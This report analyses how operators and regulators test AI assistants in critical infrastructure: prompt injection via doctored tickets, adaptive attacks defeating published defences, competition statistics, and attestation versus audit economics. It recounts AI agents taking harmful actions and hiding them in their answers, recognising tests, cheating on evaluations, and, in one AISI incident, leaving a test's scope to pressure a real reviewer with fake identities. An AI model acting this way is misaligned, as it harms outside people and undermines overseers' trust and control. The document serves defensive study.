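Repeating an attack matters most when testers check a fix. Suppose an attack on the grid operator's assistant works half the time, and the vendor's fix does nothing. If the testers run the attack once, it has an even chance of failing, and the operator may wrongly conclude that the fix worked. If they run it five times, the chance that every attempt fails is only about 3%. If the attack originally worked one time in ten, they would need to run it 29 times to bring that chance below 5%. A retest report should therefore state the number of runs.

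Hidden instructions also change what testers have to look for. In an ordinary test, they look for a way past a boundary such as a firewall. An attacker who hides an instruction in a vendor advisory doesn't need to cross one, because the vendor is allowed to send advisories and the assistant is supposed to read them. The access logs would show nothing unusual. The test therefore has to cover everyone who can write text that the assistant reads, including outsiders who can open a ticket.

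A refusal is also easy to misread. If the assistant ignores a doctored ticket that calls for a breaker to open, the model has declined to act, but nobody has learned whether the surrounding software would have stopped the command. To find out, testers can run two separate tests on a copy of the system:

1. The model test. They put doctored tickets in the document store and count how often the model tries to send a breaker command, whether or not anything blocks it.
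2. The permission test. They leave the model out, send a breaker command from the assistant's account, and see whether the software blocks it.

| | The software blocks the command | The software lets the command through |
|---|---|---|
| The model never tried to send one | Two safeguards, one of them only as good as the doctored tickets | The model's refusals are the only safeguard |
| The model sometimes tried | The breaker is safe from the assistant, but its advice may not be | An attacker can operate the breaker |

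If the model refuses all 300 doctored tickets, the permission check never receives a command, so the model test doesn't show whether the check works. The permission check is simpler to test than the model because it is ordinary software with a limited list of commands, and the test should give the same result every time. But that test doesn't cover bad advice to the engineer.

Testers should also record what the assistant does instead of relying on what it reports. In most scenarios of the competition, an attack counted as a success only if the assistant took the harmful action and its final answer gave no sign of this. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and concealed it in about 53% of those cases, which gives the published attack success rate of 8.5%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a published rate of 0.5%, but Dziemian and colleagues report concealment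 in only about 24% of cases, so it must have taken the harmful action in roughly 2% of attempts. An unsafe breaker command does the same damage whether or not the assistant mentions it, so a grid operator should ask for the rate of all harmful actions, including those the assistant disclosed.

### Twelve defences and a stronger attacker

Developers often test a defence against a fixed list of known attacks. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues re-tested 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each defence in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025). Most of the developers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

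The team followed each developer's own test procedure, added more benchmarks, and chose the kind of attack that seemed most likely to work. The automated attacks generated a text, scored the result, kept the better versions and repeated the process. More than 500 people also took part in an online competition against some of the defences. The researchers checked the successful automated attacks by hand, because the language models often used to judge such tests can also be fooled.

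These are some of the results:

| Kind of defence | Defences tested | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions to the model | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Over 95% |
| Training the model on examples of attacks | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| A separate filter that looks for attacks | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | Over 90% for the first three, 71% for PIGuard |
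| A hidden check that the attacker is assumed not to know | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew how it worked |

MetaSecAlign allows the most direct comparison between a developer's figure and an outside result. Its developers reported that 2% of attacks succeeded on a benchmark of simulated agent tasks. Nasr and colleagues reached a 96% success rate in the same setting.

The results for the first two defences suggest that the gap came from the type of attack used rather than from developers testing their own work. When the team ran the benchmark's fixed attacks against these defences, as few as 1% succeeded. When the same team switched to adaptive attacks, over 95% succeeded, though the testers were equally independent both times. An outside laboratory that ran only the fixed attacks would have confirmed the developers' reassuring numbers.

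A good score on a fixed list of attacks is therefore weak evidence that a defence is secure. All 12 defences were breakable, yet a majority (at least seven) had reported near-zero attack success rates. If a breakable defence gets such a score at least 7 times in 12, the likelihood ratio for the score can't exceed 12/7, or about 1.7. This applies to published defences, whose developers had good reason to publish flattering results. The ratio could be higher for defences in general.

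The study doesn't show how much the attacks would cost a criminal. The researchers allowed themselves a lot of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how easily. They accept that filters can stop unsophisticated attackers. They chose the defences to cover a range of techniques, so "most" means most of these 12, not most defences in general.

People collectively succeeded in every one of a selected set of scenarios, while the automated search succeeded in 69%. This compares a group of people with one program, so it doesn't show that a single expert would do better than the search. It still suggests that an operator with a small budget is likely to miss some attacks if it uses only automated tools.

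None of the 12 defences works by limiting which tools the model may use, so the study gives no reason to think a well-built permission check would fail in the same way.

### Tests of AI security products

Operators can buy some of these filters, including Google's Model Armor, one of those that adaptive attacks beat more than 90% of the time. Commercial laboratories have begun to test such products independently. SecureIQLab's *AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology* (2026) is a test plan from March, written to follow a standard from AMTSO, which sets rules for testing security software. AMTSO's listing, *SecureIQLab AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology v1.0* (2026), gives 4 April as the start of the test and 20 July as the publication date. NSS Labs, another testing company, also announced a programme for AI protection products in March.

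These announcements give plans and dates but not the number of attacks any product stopped. Compliance with a testing standard also reveals little about how hard the attacks were. A buyer reading the results should first check whether the testers could adapt their attacks to each product. If the testers used one fixed list of attacks for every product, the products may have the same weakness as the 12 published defences.

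Adversarial tests of AI in industrial control settings seem even rarer. Thapa and colleagues' criticism of offline experiments applies here too, because the best data on attacks against AI agents come from simulated offices, shops and clinics.

### Two competitions and their success rates

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* describes a public contest in which participants attacked simulated AI agents, either by talking to them directly or by hiding instructions in data that the agents would read. Gray Swan AI, a security company, ran the contest in March and April 2025 with the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models. The organisers called it the largest public contest of its kind. Dziemian and colleagues describe a follow-up contest on the same platform, which allowed only hidden instructions.

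| | *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) | Dziemian and colleagues (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | About 272,000 |
| Successful attacks | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Successes per attempt | About 3.4% | About 3.2% |

The two papers calculate their headline rates differently. The first divides successes by user sessions and reports 27.1% for hidden instructions and 5.7% for direct attacks. The second divides successes by individual attempts and reports between 0.5% and 8.5%, depending on the model. Per attempt, the overall rates are nearly equal, so the headline figures don't show that agents became much safer within a year. They don't rule out progress either, because the models, scenarios and rules all changed, and the 2025 total includes direct attacks.

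Even within one competition, the success rate depends on what counts as an attempt. In the later competition, participants could try an attack, see the agent's response, and then decide whether to submit the attack for judging. Of the 67,634 attacks they submitted, 12.8% succeeded. The rate is 3.2% when the tries they chose not to submit are also counted. An operator that receives a success rate from a vendor needs to ask which attempts the vendor counted.

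Dziemian and colleagues describe the attack success rates in their competition as an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are in a single exchange, because participants, unlike most real attackers, could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger. But the rates are averages that include beginners' failures, and a skilled attacker could do much better. When the team replayed 2,679 attacks that had already worked on at least one model, over half succeeded against the two weakest models. Against Claude Opus 4.5, 2.5% succeeded, five times the rate in the competition.

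The published margins of error are also too narrow for predicting what other attackers would achieve. For agents that use tools, the paper gives a success rate of 4.82%, with a 95% interval from 4.68% to 4.96%. An interval that narrow assumes the attempts were independent, but a few skilled people had a large influence on the results, and participants reused attacks that worked. A different group of 464 people could well have produced a rate outside that interval.

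Average success rates also don't show how successes are distributed across scenarios. Participants fooled Gemini 2.5 Pro at least once in all 37 scenarios, and Claude Opus 4.5 in 13. A low average is therefore little reassurance to an operator whose assistant resembles the one in any of those 13 scenarios. Neither paper mentions a scenario set in a power grid's control room.

Attacks that work on one model often work on others. Of the attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5, between 44% and 81% succeeded against each of the other models. Attacks that had worked on the other models succeeded much less often against Claude Opus 4.5, and none of those replayed from Alibaba's Qwen3 VL did. An attacker who can't reach a utility's assistant could therefore prepare attacks on a different model first. An operator that uses a second model to check the first should not assume that the two will fail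 independently, even if they come from different companies.

The companies that made some of the models helped pay for both competitions, and staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta co-wrote the 2026 paper. In both competitions, the organisers hid the models' names from participants, which made it hard to steer effort away from a particular company's model. They also gave each participating company the successful attacks on its own models, so a better score on those attacks later might only reflect training against them. Only 95 of the successful attacks are public, all against one model, so outsiders can't check most of the results.

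### AISI's tests of advanced models

AISI mostly tests general-purpose language models, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, so its results concern the model inside a product more than the product itself. Some of these results still matter to anyone who deploys such a product. In February 2026 AISI published an automated technique that finds ways past the safeguards of the best-defended systems. It also showed that agents' measured abilities change when evaluators give them more computing power. A test with little computing power may therefore understate what an attacker who can afford more could do with the same model.

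In September 2026, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models did. Supply-chain attacks reach a target by corrupting software it depends on.

Unlike prompt injection, this danger doesn't require an outside attacker, because an agent with broad permissions could cause harm at a utility on its own. The simulations don't show how likely that would be during a maintenance task. The permission test covers both dangers, because a working block stops a breaker command regardless of what led the model to send it.

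### When a model recognises a test

An evaluation relies on the model behaving in the test as it would in use, but the model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. Suppose, hypothetically, that the grid operator's assistant would give unsafe advice after 10% of doctored advisories in ordinary use. In 80% of the test runs, the model recognises the test from artificial names and dates and behaves safely. If it behaves as usual in the other 20%, the testers would observe unsafe advice in only 2% of all runs.

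More runs of the same kind would only give the testers a more precise estimate of the wrong number. The testers can, however, report a range. If they observe a rate of 2%, and recognising a test only ever makes the model safer, the true rate is at least 2%. If they can also show that the model recognised at most half of the runs as tests, the true rate is at most 4%. Without some limit on how often the model recognises a test, the results set no useful upper bound.

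Recognizing a test can also make a model look worse than it is. If the model treats the situation as fictional, it may take actions that it would avoid when real people could be hurt. A bad result from an obviously artificial test therefore needs checking too.

Agents can pick up such clues. In April 2026 AISI described an agent in an isolated test environment that identified AISI by name and worked out who one of its human operators was, despite the institute's countermeasures. This shows that the agent could find the information, but not that it behaved differently as a result. In July AISI reported cheating in all of its evaluations of cyber capability. Cheating distorts a result even when the model hasn't recognised a test, because the score can reflect a shortcut instead of the skill the evaluators meant to measure.

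The grid operator could make its own test harder to recognise by altering genuine old tickets and mixing them with ordinary ones. If the developer allows it, evaluators can also check a model's written reasoning or internal states for signs that it has recognised a test. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deceptive behaviour, warns that without deeper access, outside evaluators may soon struggle to verify claims about whether people can keep control of advanced models. Apollo Research is an outside evaluator and would benefit from such access, but the problem is real, because someone who sees only a model's answers has few ways to tell whether it would behave as well when unobserved.

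The permission test doesn't have this problem, because the software that blocks a breaker command does the same thing whether or not the model recognises that it is being tested.

### Tests that reached real organisations

Testing AI agents can also harm people outside the test. On 28 July 2026, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving its research systems during an evaluation. Agents meant to solve a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network had turned to real people and organisations on the internet. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to pressure the reviewer, who refused the code. AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

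Seventeen of the actions came from Anthropic's Mythos 5, and the other two from a single run with GPT-5.6 Sol. Nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 (21%) went out of bounds, compared with 1 of 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol. The 21% is not a reliable rate, because most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort by one agent, and the runs influenced each other when later agents found and used accounts that an earlier one had left behind.

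AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards to measure the most the models could do. The agents did not break out of their test environment. In some runs, faulty instructions also made the challenge look impossible to solve within the rules, though agents went out of bounds in other runs too. AISI can't yet say how far the model took the situation for a fictional test. The incident therefore shows that such behaviour is possible, but not how often an ordinary customer should expect it.

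OpenAI and Anthropic had recently reported incidents of their own. AISI concludes that harm can come both from people who misuse public models and from capable agents that exceed their authorised scope during internal research or privileged testing. Unlike the network scans that disrupted old industrial equipment, AISI's evaluation affected organisations that had not agreed to any test.

One possible response is to test less. Evaluators reply that the incidents call for better containment. AISI says that it exists to uncover this kind of behaviour in controlled conditions, before more capable systems are widely deployed. If nobody ran such tests, the models would be no safer, and a customer might be the first to find out. AISI has announced three kinds of change:

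- Evaluators must justify internet access each time, and finer controls will limit what agents can reach.
- Monitoring will run during the evaluation and be able to block actions that are out of scope. The alert in July came from general security monitoring, three days after the behaviour began.
- Evaluators will assume that a capable model may exceed its task, and will check that the task can be solved in the intended way.

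The reply is persuasive as long as the containment works. The reviewer who rejected the malicious code had never agreed to be AISI's final safeguard, and AISI admits that in several cases only human vigilance prevented a worse outcome. In October 2026, AISI published an update on its security changes and the work still to do.

Containment is also a serious problem for tests of hacking ability, because an agent without internet access may do less than a real attacker could. It is a smaller problem for the grid operator, who can test an offline copy of the assistant with dummy controls that record each command but pass none on. This test can show whether a doctored ticket makes the assistant send a dangerous command.

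### The security of outside evaluators

Giving outsiders access to a model creates risks even if the model behaves perfectly. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, examine these risks for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank. They drew on three workshops and other consultations with 39 experts in all, and identified seven categories of risk:

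- theft of the model
- reconstruction of its abilities from details of how developers built it
- tampering with the model
- bypassing its safeguards
- accidental exposure of sensitive information
- theft of an evaluator's login details
- access that stays open after the evaluation ends

In 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full model soon appeared on a public file-sharing network.

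The report rates how much each kind of access adds to each risk. It rates permission to change a model's internal workings as the most dangerous, and permission only to ask questions as among the least. The ratings draw on published research, known incidents and expert opinion, and Hurel and colleagues call them indicative. They acknowledge that some of the threats are hypothetical and that several of their examples did not involve evaluators. Google, which has an interest in the terms on which outsiders examine its models, supported the project. Even so, the report argues for a shared framework that matches protections to each evaluation, "not a blanket restriction".

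The RUSI report appeared in May 2026, before that summer's disclosures, and deals mainly with people who misuse access or make mistakes. It mentions misbehaving models but largely sets them aside. An evaluation needs protection against both. A developer could follow all the report's advice on passwords and contracts and still have an incident like AISI's, and AISI's new network controls wouldn't stop an evaluator from losing a laptop.

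The report covers access to advanced models at their developers, but much of it applies to a utility. The grid operator's testers may receive an account on the assistant and a copy of the operator's manuals and grid notes, and by the end they may also have a list of attacks that work. The report rates accidental exposure as a high risk for evaluation results. The operator could set the testers' accounts to expire automatically, keep the copied documents on its own machines, and agree in advance who may see the list of attacks and when the testers must delete it.

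### What a model's score says about one installation

Suppose the vendor tells the grid operator that its assistant uses a model with a success rate of 0.5% in a public competition. The figure answers only some of the operator's questions:

| Question about the assistant | What the competition shows | What the operator still has to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Can a hidden instruction influence it? | Very probably, because participants fooled every model | How often this happens with the vendor's own instructions, filters and settings |
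| Who could plant one? | Nothing | Who can edit the tickets, manuals and advisories |
| Could it then operate equipment? | Nothing | Whether the permission test blocks the command |
| Would an engineer notice? | Only that an agent's answer may give no sign of the attack | How engineers respond to a bad recommendation in a drill |

Dziemian and colleagues warn against treating their rates as measures of security in real deployments. The ranking of models is probably more useful than the rates, since it stayed broadly similar when the team replayed the successful attacks. An operator could reasonably prefer a model ranked near the top. General ability is a poorer guide, because the correlation between a model's score on a difficult science test and its resistance to attack was weak and not statistically significant.

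A model's settings can also affect how often attacks succeed. The organisers switched off step-by-step reasoning in most of the models. In the one model they tested both ways, 30% of the replayed attacks succeeded with reasoning on and 35% with it off. If a vendor's product uses different settings, the competition did not test exactly the system being sold.

Even if a model is easily fooled and scores badly, an assistant built on it could be safe from a particular harm if the surrounding software blocks the relevant command. An assistant with permission to do anything could be dangerous even if it uses the best model. When the vendor replaces the model, the operator has to repeat the model test and the drill with its engineers, but it needs to repeat the permission test only if the update could have changed the assistant's permissions or the software that enforces them.

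## How oversight schemes combine attestation and testing

A transmission operator can test its AI assistant's permissions and hold a drill with its engineers, but it may do neither unless a regulator or customer asks to see the results. Regulators and customers differ widely in the proof they require, from a signed declaration to a months-long test attack on live systems.

### High-risk AI in the EU

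The EU AI Act (2024) treats an AI system as high-risk if its provider intends it as a safety component in road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The provider, usually the vendor that sells the system under its own name, must show that the system meets the Act's requirements before selling it.

Article 43 lets providers of these infrastructure systems self-attest, with no outside body involved. The provider checks its own quality management and technical documentation against the Act, signs a declaration of conformity, and keeps the declaration available to national authorities for ten years.

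Under Article 15's cybersecurity requirement, a high-risk system must resist attempts by unauthorised people to change its use, outputs or performance by exploiting its weaknesses. Where appropriate, the provider's measures must deal with poisoned training data, tampered pre-trained components, attacks on confidentiality, and inputs designed to make the model err. A doctored incident ticket would probably count as such an input. But Article 15 sets no maximum success rate for attacks and doesn't require an outsider to attempt any, so a provider that tried only a fixed list of known attacks could attest to compliance in good faith.

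The declaration still has some legal force. A provider must repeat the assessment after a substantial modification, and breaches of its duties can cost it up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The operator has lighter duties. It must follow the provider's instructions, assign trained people to oversee the system and keep the system's logs for at least six months. Those logs could help an auditor find out what the assistant did.

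The grid operator's assistant may not count as high-risk. An assistant that only sorts incidents may not be a safety component, and Article 6 exempts some systems that pose no significant risk, such as those that only do preparatory work. The provider makes this judgement first, so whether the high-risk rules apply can depend on the provider's own assessment.

These duties were to start in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as critical infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

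### Attacks on banks and audits of utilities

EU law is much stricter about testing in finance. Under the Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, regulators select financial institutions that must undergo a threat-led penetration test at least every three years. The test is a red-team exercise that imitates the attackers most likely to target the institution. It covers live systems that support critical functions, and the attack phase lasts at least 12 weeks.

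The institution may use its own testers if the regulator approves, but it must hire outsiders for every third test. The largest banks must always use outsiders. Regulators approve the scope, receive a summary of the findings and a plan for fixing them, and then issue an attestation that the test followed the rules. The test has no pass mark, so an institution can receive the attestation even if the testers broke in.

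These rules apply to information systems in general. Testers would therefore attack a bank's AI assistant only if it belonged to a system in scope, and even then they might ignore it if they found an easier route.

In North America, regional bodies generally audit electric transmission operators every three years against mandatory security standards, and utilities certify and report on their own compliance between audits. One standard requires a vulnerability assessment every 15 months, which the utility may do on paper. For control systems with the highest impact, the utility must also run an active assessment every three years, which it may do in a test environment. Neither the audits nor the assessments have to include a simulated attack.

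The grid standards mainly cover equipment whose failure or misuse would affect the grid within 15 minutes. An assistant that only advises engineers could therefore fall outside them, even if an engineer could act on its bad advice within that time.

Live tests are riskier for a utility than for a bank, which can usually restore a damaged database from a backup. That risk is a reason to test a copy of the utility's assistant rather than skip testing.

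### What twenty jurisdictions require

Rules that rely on self-assessment are also common outside Europe. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examines laws, guidance, strategies and draft bills in places that host no developer of the most advanced models. These include the EU, the United Kingdom, Japan, India, Brazil and Kenya, but not the United States or China.

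Researchers found 136 provisions on evaluating or verifying AI. Ninety of them (66%) provide for self-assessment, and 30 (22%) allow assessment by an independent third party. Some provisions offer a choice and count in both groups. Only six of the 136 are in binding law, and only two of those six apply to the company that built the model: Article 30 of South Korea's AI law and Article 55 of the EU AI Act. Article 55 requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to carry out adversarial testing, but they may do it without a third party.

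Most provisions that name safety testing specify no threshold, benchmark or condition for failure, so two regulators could both require "testing" and accept very different evidence.

Schwab and colleagues counted provisions in documents, which doesn't measure how often anyone is tested. Because they recorded one provision per section, a long guideline counts for more than a short law. Australia alone contributes 25 of the 136 provisions. The researchers also chose the jurisdictions deliberately and studied rules on general-purpose AI, so the 66% does not describe the rules for infrastructure.

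Some requirements for outside review reach infrastructure operators through established regulators. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates, for example, has issued guidance telling licensed financial institutions to have qualified outsiders review the cybersecurity of their AI suppliers every year. Schwab and colleagues describe this as ordinary supplier management that now covers AI because banks buy it. A utility regulator could extend its existing supplier rules to AI in the same way, without waiting for an AI law.

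### How the Pentagon suspended outside assessments

The US Department of Defense had planned to rely less on contractors' self-assessments under its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) programme, which covers companies that handle sensitive but unclassified defence information. Phase 1 began in November 2025 and relies on self-assessment. Phase 2, due on 10 November 2026, would have required many contractors to pass an assessment by an accredited outside company.

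The Department of War suspended Phase 2 of CMMC on 13 July 2026. According to its *About CMMC* web page, contractors with more sensitive data must still assess themselves against NIST's 110 requirements every three years and affirm their compliance every year. The department also carries out "select government-led assessments", but it does not explain on that page how it selects contractors for them.

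The outside assessors would have checked contractors against the same 110 requirements by examining records and settings and interviewing staff. They would not have tried to break in as a red team would, so the dispute is mainly about independence rather than adversarial testing.

The department's first reason was cost. MeriTalk's *DOD Codifies Pause of CMMC Phase 2* reports that the department cited estimates from the federal Small Business Administration (SBA) of $593,800 per certification for small firms that need an outside assessment and $388,600 for those that can assess themselves. These figures suggest that most of the cost would remain without the outside assessment. If the two groups of firms are otherwise alike, dropping it saves about $205,000 per certification, or 35%.

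Much of that remainder may be security work that contracts already required. The Department of Defense's *CMMC FAQs*, published before the suspension, excluded the cost of meeting existing contract requirements from the cost of CMMC. If the SBA included such work, its figures overstate the cost the certification programme added.

The department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, gave another reason in September: "Compliance doesn't equal security." She called compliance a check at one point in time and said that CMMC did not address how to make a manufacturing line resilient. Both criticisms are fair, but they apply equally to self-assessments against the same requirements, so they support improving the tests more than removing the outside assessor.

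Davies said that over half of the more than 1,100 responses to the department's request for comments favoured a pause and some degree of reform. The respondents were not a random sample, and support for some degree of reform covers a wide range of views. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement (2026), an association of federal contractors, supported the suspension. Even the Cyber AB, which accredits the assessors, supported cutting duplicate paperwork and inconsistent interpretations.

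The Cyber AB, which has an obvious interest in the programme, nevertheless defended outside assessment and called its market-based approach the "converse of bureaucracy". Two years earlier, MITRE (2024), a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, had argued that in-person, independent audits were a "fundamental necessity" to ensure contractors met their obligations. MORSECORP's inflated score supports MITRE's point, though it is a single case.

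A 3 September memo then directed contracting officers to remove requirements for third-party assessments from existing contracts and open solicitations. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon task force to review CMMC hits the ground running* (2026) reported that a task force had 60 days from July to recommend reforms and that Davies promised to make its report public. Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported that the task force had outlined several short- and medium-term steps by late October.

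Lyndon Lattie, who runs a five-person company, testified at a congressional hearing on 18 November, when Phase 2 was still on hold. He said the task force had concluded that clearer marking of sensitive information was the best way to reduce the number of firms that face these costs, according to MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking*. Lattie also said that "the answer is not to lower the bar", and clearer marking would reduce the number of firms that need an assessment without weakening the assessment.

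Private buyers may keep some pressure on suppliers to get certified. In a survey by Redspin, a company whose staff include CMMC assessors, 78% of respondents were still working towards certification or already had it. Only 23% of the prime contractors said they were relaxing the Phase 2 requirements for their subcontractors (MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause*). Redspin gains from demand for certificates, and firms that care about certification may have been more likely to answer.

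### The case for self-attestation

The best argument for self-attestation is that it can cover every operator. At its fiscal year 2024 pace of on-site inspections, EPA would take 48 years to visit every US water system that has to certify its risk assessment. Without attestations, a regulator would have no information about most operators in the meantime.

Cost matters most for small operators. Lattie's company received a quote of just under $200,000, or about $40,000 per employee, to prepare for an assessment, pay the assessor and fix whatever would prevent it from passing. A small water utility with a similar bill might have to postpone the repairs that the assessment was supposed to encourage.

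Qualified testers are also scarce, particularly for AI in control rooms. If a regulator requires tests before there are enough qualified testers, operators will probably hire hurried or inexperienced ones, whose tests may be no better evidence of security than self-attestation.

Attestation is faster too. A vendor can replace the model behind an assistant overnight. The operator can then check its settings and sign a new statement within days, while a new test might take months to arrange. Attestation also avoids the risks of giving outsiders access to the system.

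Signing an attestation also exposes an operator to legal liability if the statement is false. On 3 November 2026 the Department of Justice announced a $13 million settlement with the aerospace contractors ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace, according to Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026). The government alleged that they had lacked required controls and submitted inaccurate assessments, but did not allege that anyone had broken into their systems. NCMBC's *CMMC Updates* points out that suspending outside assessments makes the accuracy of these signed statements more important.

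Liability can be slow, however. The government's allegations against the two companies went back to January 2018, nearly nine years before the settlement. Liability also depends on someone discovering the false statement, which is difficult if nobody checks.

Self-attestation can encourage candour if operators that report their own faults get lower penalties. Under the False Claims Act, a contractor that defrauds the US government normally owes three times the government's loss, plus penalties. A court can reduce the multiple to two if the contractor reports the violation within 30 days of learning of it and before any enforcement begins, and cooperates fully. Operators often know about faults that a short outside test would miss, so a regulator could learn a lot if the reduction were large enough.

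### The case for independent testing

Independent testing can reveal faults that the operator doesn't know about, which penalties for lying cannot do. With a new technology such as AI agents, operators may well make false attestations by mistake more often than on purpose.

Expecting a test can also lead an operator to improve security beforehand. If the operator expects testers to try unsigned documents, it has a reason to try some first. Attestation gives it less reason to check, because it can sign the attestation without doing so. After a test, the operator has a specific attack to block, while a questionnaire may show only that a control is "partly implemented".

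A regulator also needs independent tests to estimate how many attestations are false. Testing even a few randomly chosen operators would make thousands of other operators' attestations more informative.

Besides paying the testers, an organisation needs staff to prepare for the test, supervise it and fix any problems found. Testers may also disrupt equipment or lose sensitive information. Making tests mandatory can lead to poor ones. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) support independent audits of AI developers but warn that these could become a "checkbox exercise". They also warn that the number of auditors has to grow quickly without a fall in quality.

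An oversight scheme also needs a way to pay for independent testing. The trial with pollution auditors in India showed how much letting the audited party choose and pay the auditor can distort results. Taxpayers could pay instead, but the testers would then compete with schools and hospitals for money. A levy on all operators avoids both problems. The regulator collects the money, chooses the testers and pays them the same fee whatever they find. Utilities would probably pass the cost on to customers, who also benefit if the tests prevent an outage.

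In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues also want to separate those who pay from those who evaluate, without burdening taxpayers. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on alternatives to payment by the audited company. They also call for disclosure of financial ties and waiting periods before auditors take jobs at companies they might audit. Many people in both groups work for organisations that evaluate AI, so they too could gain if outside evaluation were required.

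### How audits and penalties deter false statements

Regulators don't have to test everyone to make lying unprofitable. Let $q$ be the share of attestations that the regulator checks at random, $d$ the chance that a check exposes a false one, $F$ the penalty and $G$ the operator's gain from lying. An operator that cares only about its average costs has no reason to lie if

$$q\,d\,F \ge G \quad\Rightarrow\quad F \ge \frac{G}{q\,d}$$

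Suppose a grid operator could save $300,000 a year (an invented figure) by attesting that its assistant rejects unsigned documents while leaving that check switched off.

| Share of attestations checked | Chance that a check exposes a false one | Overall chance of being caught | Smallest penalty that deters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 80% | 1.6% | $18.75 million |
| 5% | 80% | 4% | $7.5 million |
| 20% | 80% | 16% | $1.875 million |
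| 20% | 30% | 6% | $5 million |
| 50% | 80% | 40% | $750,000 |

The two rows with 20% differ only in the quality of the check. An inspector who loads a harmless unsigned document into the system might expose 80% of false statements, while one who only reads the policy and an exported settings file might expose 30%. With the weaker check, the penalty has to be more than two and a half times as high.

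A regulator needs to check utilities often enough that a credible fine will deter false answers. Checking almost nobody would save money, but the fine would have to be enormous. A small utility can't pay $18.75 million, and a court may refuse to impose that much for one false answer. A fine on a publicly owned utility also falls on its customers.

Whistleblowers also help deter false attestations. If the regulator checks 5% of attestations and there is a separate 5% chance that an employee reports a false one, the overall chance of being caught rises from 4% to 8.8%. The smallest penalty that deters lying then falls from $7.5 million to about $3.4 million.

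Operators also differ in how much they gain from lying. If the regulator checks 20% of attestations and the penalty is $2 million, a false attestation costs $320,000 on average, just enough to deter the operator in the example. Another utility that would have to spend $3 million to comply would still gain by lying. The operators furthest from compliance are therefore the hardest to deter, unless the penalty increases with the money they save or the regulator checks them more often.

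The same numbers can be used to calculate how much to reduce the penalty for operators that come forward. Suppose an operator learns, after signing, that its check was off all year. Quietly switching the check back on wouldn't reduce the chance of being caught, because the auditors would read the old logs. Staying silent would cost the operator $320,000 on average. If coming forward halved the $2 million penalty, the operator would pay $1 million, so silence would still be cheaper. The discount would have to be at least 84% for coming forward to cost no more than silence.

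By this reasoning, the False Claims Act's reduction in damages from three times the loss to two gives a contractor reason to confess only if it thinks its chance of being caught is above two thirds. This calculation leaves out legal fees, additional penalties and harm to the contractor's reputation, which could make confessing more or less attractive. A regulator that wants operators to confess must either catch a large share of those that stay silent or waive nearly all of the penalty for those that confess.

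### Random checks and tests scaled to consequence

A regulator could use these calculations to design a mixed scheme in which every operator attests and inspectors check a random sample by trying to make the attested control fail. If there are 1,000 operators and each check costs $50,000, checking 5% of them would cost $2.5 million a year, which a levy averaging $2,500 per operator would cover. Checking 20% would cost $10 million, and checking everyone would cost $50 million.

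Inspectors can also visit operators they find suspicious, as long as they report those results separately from the random sample. The Pentagon already combines self-assessments with some government-led assessments, so it could select some operators at random for the latter and publish the results without bringing Phase 2 back.

Another approach is to scale testing to the harm a failure could cause. The EU's financial rules do this by reserving threat-led tests for selected institutions. Suppose 50 of 1,000 infrastructure operators each serve millions of people, and a full red-team exercise costs $300,000. Testing those 50 every three years would cost $5 million a year, and random checks of 5% of the other 950 would add about $2.4 million. Giving all 1,000 a full exercise every three years would cost $100 million a year.

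But a utility's size alone is a poor guide to how much harm a failure could cause, because hundreds of small utilities might use the same assistant, and one corrupted update could reach them all. A regulator could partly solve this by testing the shared product once, with the vendor's cooperation, and then checking each utility's permissions and settings separately. The EU's financial rules already allow several institutions to test a shared supplier together.

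### Assurance levels and licensed verifiers

Two other designs come from debates about companies that develop the most capable AI models. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit of such a company deserves. At higher levels, auditors rely less on what the company gives them, make fewer assumptions, and examine the whole organisation rather than mainly a particular system.

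Level 1 matches the best current practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as the baseline for all developers of such models. They recommend Level 2, which involves more confidential information and relies less on the company's statements, as a near-term goal for the companies closest to the state of the art. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. At Level 4, auditors could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important.

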